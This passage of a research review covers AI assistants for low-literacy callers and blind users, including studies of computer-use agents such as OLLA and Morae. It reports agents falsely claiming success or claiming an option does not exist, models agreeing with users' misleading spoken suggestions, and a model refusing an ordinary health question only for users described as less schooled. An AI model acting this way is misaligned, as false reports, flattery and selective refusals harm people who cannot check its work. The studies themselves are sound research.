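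### From health workers to callers who cannot read

The ASHAs saw written answers, shown as images of WhatsApp messages, and could reread them. A researcher read the instructions aloud because the women's literacy varied, but 87% of them had gone beyond middle school. The ASHAs judged one answer at a time and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a woman who hears advice once over the phone.

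The health department's advantage is the finding least likely to apply to untrained callers. The women caught its mistakes because the official tone reminded them of their training, which a mother phoning about a feverish baby has not had. If she believes the government is speaking, she may be more likely to follow a wrong answer. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could use the friendly style for general questions and the official one, citing the guideline, for doses and referrals. That might help a health worker who knows the guideline, but it could make a wrong dose more convincing to an untrained caller.

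The friend's effect seems more likely to carry over, since people need no training to trust a peer's story. Users can also give a spoken assistant a persona that its developers didn't choose. FarmChat had no name or character, but six farmers called it "didi", or elder sister, because it had a female voice. Developers of services such as the phone line in Zambia therefore can't assume that callers hear a neutral source.

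Schooling might also matter among the ASHAs. The less educated and less experienced women tended to accept more wrong advice, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and only about eight of the 61 had no more than a middle-school education. Researchers could test the question directly by playing right and wrong answers to people who can't read, asking what they would do, and correcting every error at the end of the session, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

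### The same errors heard and read

Some of the difference between readers and listeners comes from speech itself. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants got the same short passages on general knowledge in one of three forms: a voice assistant, a chatbot that typed out its answer, or a page from an online encyclopedia. Half of the passages were accurate, and the rest contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was.

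In both experiments, people who listened were slightly worse at telling accurate passages from faulty ones than people who read the static page, and they found the information slightly more credible overall. Removing brand names such as Alexa and Wikipedia in the second experiment made no difference, so the results don't depend on people's opinions of the brands.

Anderl and colleagues expected listeners to put less thought into what they heard, since they couldn't go back over it. Listeners did find the information harder to follow, but reported about as much mental effort as readers. They may have been worse at spotting errors partly because a conversation makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and people generally expect a speaker to tell the truth. The results for the typing chatbot partly support this. In the second experiment, its readers were also worse at spotting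 errors than readers of the static page, but the first experiment found no clear difference.

The participants were literate people recruited online, who listened but didn't ask the questions themselves. The results show what people lose by listening instead of reading, but someone who can't read doesn't have that choice. People who have always relied on listening might remember speech better than these participants did, or be less used to doubting a recorded voice, and the experiments can't show which.

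A spoken passage can also mislead by leaving something out. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* found that when people chose between restaurants with some information missing, getting the information through a conversation affected their choices.

Someone who doubts a spoken answer can ask again, but the way they ask may change the answer. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested models that take in sound and found that their answers matched a user's misleading suggestion more often when the suggestion was spoken than when it was typed. A farmer who asks, "Isn't it two spoonfuls?" may hear the assistant agree, as the woman with the spray bottles did in the live video study. Asking "How many spoonfuls?" again avoids this because it doesn't suggest a number.

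### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A listener with little schooling may also get worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short description of the user before each question. One read, in part, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there".

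The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in one of these experiments. The researchers changed only the user's education and country, and kept the hobbies and other details the same.

| Model | No description | American, well educated | Iranian, well educated | American, little schooling | Iranian, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
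| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude Opus did much worse for the Iranian with little schooling than with no description, but almost as well for the well-educated Iranian. GPT-4 hardly changed, though in another experiment with different descriptions it lost two or three points on science questions when the user had little schooling. Llama did worse with every description, including the well-educated American's, so the extra text may simply have confused this small model. On the questions about misconceptions, though, it did slightly better with these descriptions than without one.

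Claude lost some points because it refused to answer. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It wouldn't tell one such user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for everyone else. A woman who wants to avoid getting pregnant might ask a health line the same question.

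Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may have learned prejudice against non-native English speakers from their training data. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer ones that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to tell less informed users what they expect to hear. The study didn't test either explanation.

Real callers don't introduce themselves like this. The descriptions were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and all the questions were in typed English. The models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them with better ones. But an assistant may infer similar details from a stored profile or from the caller's grammar. FarmChat's researchers noticed that some farmers who couldn't read spoke grammatically incomplete Hindi, and those farmers would be the easiest for a model to identify as unschooled.

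Before any caller is at risk, a service could test whether its model's advice changes with the caller's wording. It could ask the model the same question about a pesticide twice, once in schoolbook Hindi and once in the words of a farmer who never went to school, and compare the doses in the two answers.

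## Agents that operate a computer for a blind user

A computer-use agent takes an instruction such as "save this file as a PDF", works through the menus, clicks and types, then reports in words what it has done. This could spare a blind person a long search through menus with a screen reader. However, the report comes from the program that did the work. A user can decide not to follow wrong advice, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time the user hears its report.

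### How an agent works

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues built OLLA, an agent for Windows computers, and describe it in *Are We There Yet?* (2026). A blind user opens it with a keyboard shortcut and gives a command. OLLA takes a screenshot and collects the UI tree, a list of the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen with their names and positions. It sends both to a language model, together with the command and the most recent steps. The model returns one action, such as clicking a button called "Export", and OLLA carries it out and plays a sound. OLLA then repeats the cycle with a new screenshot until the model returns "done".

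When an agent reports that a task is done, it relies on the model's judgement, without confirmation from Word or Excel. In one attempt to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent opened the export menu and chose PDF but never clicked the final Save button.

Agents point, click and type much as sighted people do, so a sighted user can watch and take over (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026, *A11y-CUA Dataset*). A blind user mostly depends on the agent's own account, which can be badly wrong. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged only 189 of them correct.

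In 113 of the other cases the agent had failed, for example by adding the "cheapest" item to the cart without sorting by price. In the remaining 182, the user's request had left something open, such as the travel date or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent had gone ahead without asking. Some users might not have minded. Even without those 182 cases, 37% of the agent's reports of success were false. The agent ran on GPT-4, so current agents should do better.

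### Three weeks with an agent

In Kodandaram's diary study, eight blind people aged 24 to 68 used OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. The researchers asked for at least ten commands a day and collected 1,258 across 12 applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook, Zoom and Spotify. The agent ran on the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the team later repeated the commands with four other models. Four annotators carried out each task themselves to find the necessary steps, then judged the agents' attempts.

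| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude could be due to chance. The test conditions also differed, because GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers while the other models started from freshly opened applications.

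An agent can get most steps right and still have a low success rate, because one wrong step can spoil a task. When GPT-5 only partly completed a task, it had done 68% of the necessary steps on average.

GPT-5 completed 65% of commands in Calculator, its best result, and 35% in OneNote, its worst. It was good at tasks with an obvious button, such as changing a font or inserting a page break. The overall rate depends on what people chose to ask. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped asking for the kinds of tasks that had failed before. The daily target may also have led people to give it tasks they would normally have done themselves.

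### Failures that a blind user could detect

Kodandaram and colleagues classified the failures but did not report how often participants noticed them, so the last column of the table is inferred from what a screen reader can announce. The counts are for GPT-5, and they overlap because an attempt could have several faults.

| Failure | Cases | Example | How a blind user could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
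| Misidentifying a button or its place | 147 of 597 unsuccessful attempts | Looked for the password option under the wrong tab | Close the file and see whether it asks for a password |
| Missing an option behind a menu | 128 of 597 | Stopped at the largest table in the quick menu when asked for 15 by 15 | Have the screen reader announce the table's size |
| Following steps learned elsewhere | 102 of 597 | Used Word's steps in OneNote | Look for the expected change |
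| Choosing a default | 68 of 597 | Made a flat pie chart instead of a 3D one | Difficult unless the program names the chart type |
| Losing track of earlier steps | 61 of 597 | Added a sheet in Excel but couldn't return to the previous one | Listen for the sheet's name |
| Writing a wrong formula | 35 of 597 | Gave an incomplete formula for an average | Read the formula, since the result may sound plausible |
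| Dropping part of the request | 89 of 431 partly completed tasks | Changed the font but not its size | Ask the screen reader for the formatting |
| Not knowing when to stop | 76 of 431 | Kept adding sheets to a workbook | Notice the repeated sounds, or go through the sheets |

Blind users can check an agent's work on a document more easily than an AI's reading of a photographed medicine label, because a screen reader reads the document itself and doesn't rely on the agent's account. The difficulty is knowing when to check. A user who asked for 14-point Arial can check the size in a few seconds, but that may take almost as long as changing it by hand. A user who asked the agent to password-protect a file and then emailed it straight away might never discover that it had no password.

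A false claim that something can't be done is harder to catch. When a participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent reported that no such option existed. A sighted user might find the option in the margins menu, but a blind user who doesn't know the menu has little reason to doubt the answer and may stop trying.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of attempting tasks they should recognise as impossible and refuse. In Peng's field study, 28 of 604 commands asked for something the website couldn't do, such as booking a hotel on the site of the retailer Target. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Do It!?* that computer-use agents tend to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible or safe.

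Users can check an agent's work with a screen reader only if the page is accessible, and they have most reason to want an agent when it isn't. Agents also do worse on inaccessible pages. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (from the newsletter A11y explained, 2026) describes a test by AudioEye, an accessibility company, in which agents completed 31% of tasks on the least accessible of six websites and 96% after the company fixed the problems. AudioEye has an interest in the result, but there is a plausible reason for it. OLLA's UI tree comes from a Windows accessibility interface that screen readers also use, so a button without a name is a problem for both.

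Where the agent runs also affects whether blind users can check its work. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser and showed the user pictures of it, so people in Peng's later experiment couldn't examine the page with their own screen readers. One participant "often felt uncertain" whether a change had taken effect.

### Why a conversational browser did better

In a 2026 experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people, Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues compared a conversational browsing prototype with screen readers (*Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*). Participants succeeded at more tasks and had a better experience with the prototype, according to A11y explained.

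*Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*, by Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues, describes the plan for what appears to be the same experiment. Their prototype, ConWeb, sits between the browser and the website. It arranges the contents of each page into a tree, which the user explores through conversation instead of line by line. Each participant was to use both ConWeb and a screen reader on the website of the Italian city of Bari. The four tasks were only to find information: how to book an appointment, which services people visited most, how to request an identity card and how to pay the waste tax.

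If a conversational browser misunderstands such a question, it opens the wrong page, and the user can ask again. OLLA had to change a document or a setting, and a wrong change remained until somebody noticed and reversed it. The researchers in Bari also chose one website and four tasks, while the diary participants could ask for anything in 12 applications.

The two studies also measured success differently. Esposito and colleagues compared a person using ConWeb with a person using a screen reader. Kodandaram and colleagues made no such comparison and scored each command separately, so a request that failed and then succeeded when rephrased counted as one failure and one success. An agent that completes half of its tasks could still help someone who would complete fewer without it.

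Peng's team had the four people from its field study do a set of tasks with the agent and with a screen reader alone. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task, and 25% with the screen reader, taking 217 seconds. The percentages are rough because the group was tiny and half of the tasks involved an ambiguous choice. Still, the results show that an agent can save time even when it is unreliable.

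Piro, Di Fede and colleagues have since extended ConWeb to web forms (*Leveraging LLMs for Voice-Based form Filling on the Web*, 2026). Testing that version on real applications would be closer to the diary study, because a wrong entry could remain after the conversation.

### Whether better models will be enough

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that more capable agents won't solve these problems on their own. They say developers assume users can check a result at a glance and correct mistakes easily. A more confident agent that does more without asking could therefore make things worse for a blind person who can't see its errors. Hu, Yan and colleagues want developers to judge an assistant by whether it completes the task and whether its user can check the result and recover from mistakes.

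A11y explained draws on 778 examples of assistance for blind and visually impaired people, which Hu and colleagues collected from 417 publications from 2012 to 2025. A hundred of the examples concern web pages, email and app interfaces. The paper calls these 778 examples "real-world assistance instances", but Hu and colleagues didn't run agents on them. The collection shows what researchers have studied and can't show how often agents fail, or whether the failures would persist with better models.

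In the diary study, outright failures fell from 28.8% with the weakest model to 13.2% with the strongest, and the share of tasks completed rose by nearly as much. But every model left about a third of tasks partly completed, which is awkward for a blind user, who has to work out how far the agent got before finishing or reversing the work. The study tested only five models, too few to rule out that a sufficiently good one would leave fewer tasks partly completed.

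### Pauses, progress sounds and undo

Peng and colleagues designed their agent, Morae, to pause when a request leaves a choice open. At each step, the model checks whether several options fit the request or whether something is missing. If so, Morae describes the differences and offers a short form that works with a screen reader. It plays a click when it presses a button and a typing sound when it fills in a field. At the end it reports the outcome, and the user can ask a second model to check the screen.

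Ten blind and low-vision people tried nine tasks on a shopping site, Google Calendar and Google Docs with each of three agents. One was TaxyAI, the browser agent on which the researchers had built Morae. It had none of Morae's new features.

| Agent | Tasks completed, out of nine | Time per task | Awareness of the result, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxyAI | 2.6 | 56 seconds | 2.6 |
| Operator | 3.9 | 87 seconds | 4.6 |
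| Morae | 5.5 | 129 seconds | 6.4 |

Morae took 43 seconds longer per task than Operator, mainly because people were listening to options and choosing. If the averages include failed tasks, people spent about 212 seconds for each completed task with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI, so the pauses added little time per completed task. Including the time needed to discover and repair failures would probably favour Morae. The awareness ratings measure how well informed people felt, not how many errors they caught.

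In a separate test on 256 tasks, about four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator. Needless questions take up listening time, and people who hear too many may start agreeing without paying attention. One participant was happy for the agent to proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting to control this.

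Steps that can't be undone may be easier to identify. A developer could write a fixed rule that the agent must ask before it sends, buys or deletes anything, without relying on the model to detect an ambiguity. Diary participants wanted this. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. Hu and colleagues also propose that the agent's freedom to act depend on the risk, so that it confirms a taxi's destination but doesn't ask needless questions about minor tasks.

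When an agent pauses for confirmation, what the user hears matters as much as the pause. Suppose the agent has attached the wrong file to an email. If it bases its question on the original request, it will ask, "Shall I send the March report to Anna?", and the user will say yes. If a program reads the recipient and file name from the email itself, the user hears "March draft" and can stop the agent from sending it. Reading out these details takes only a few seconds.

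No study here measured how often blind users reject a wrong action when an agent asks them to confirm it. In Peng's field study, the researchers told the agent not to complete purchases or delete documents without the user. One task in the later experiment was to buy a bestselling item, but the researchers measured time, completed tasks and whether choices matched people's preferences.

Peng and colleagues also suggest ending a task with a question such as "accept or undo?", but they didn't test undo separately. Undo adds almost no listening time when the task succeeds, but it helps only if the user discovers the error, and it can't recall a payment. After a partly completed task, undo should restore the document to its state before the command, since reversing only the last click would leave the earlier changes in place. An agent could do this by saving a copy before it starts.

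### Guidance instead of action

Some diary participants sometimes wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar window, find a hidden button or tell them what had changed, instead of doing the task for them. One hoped to learn the steps and do them alone next time. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, which was built for this purpose and gives step-by-step instructions, suited to a screen reader, for the user to carry out. This is slower than having an agent do the task, but the screen reader can announce the result of each step, so the user is likely to notice a wrong instruction before the end. AskEase can't help much on a page that the screen reader can't operate.

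### Agents released in 2026

Meta introduced Muse, a general-purpose agent, in September 2026. According to A11y explained, it handles emails, forms and shopping, and Meta says it asks for approval before sending an email or buying something. As of early December, no study of blind people using it appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether a screen reader user hears enough in the approval request to notice a wrong recipient or price.

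Kodandaram and colleagues have published their participants' anonymised commands, so other researchers could give the same 1,258 tasks to a current model and measure how much the success rate has risen. But replaying the commands involves no users, so it couldn't show whether blind people notice the remaining errors. To find that out, researchers would have to ask participants after each task whether they thought it had succeeded, and compare their answers with the state of the document.
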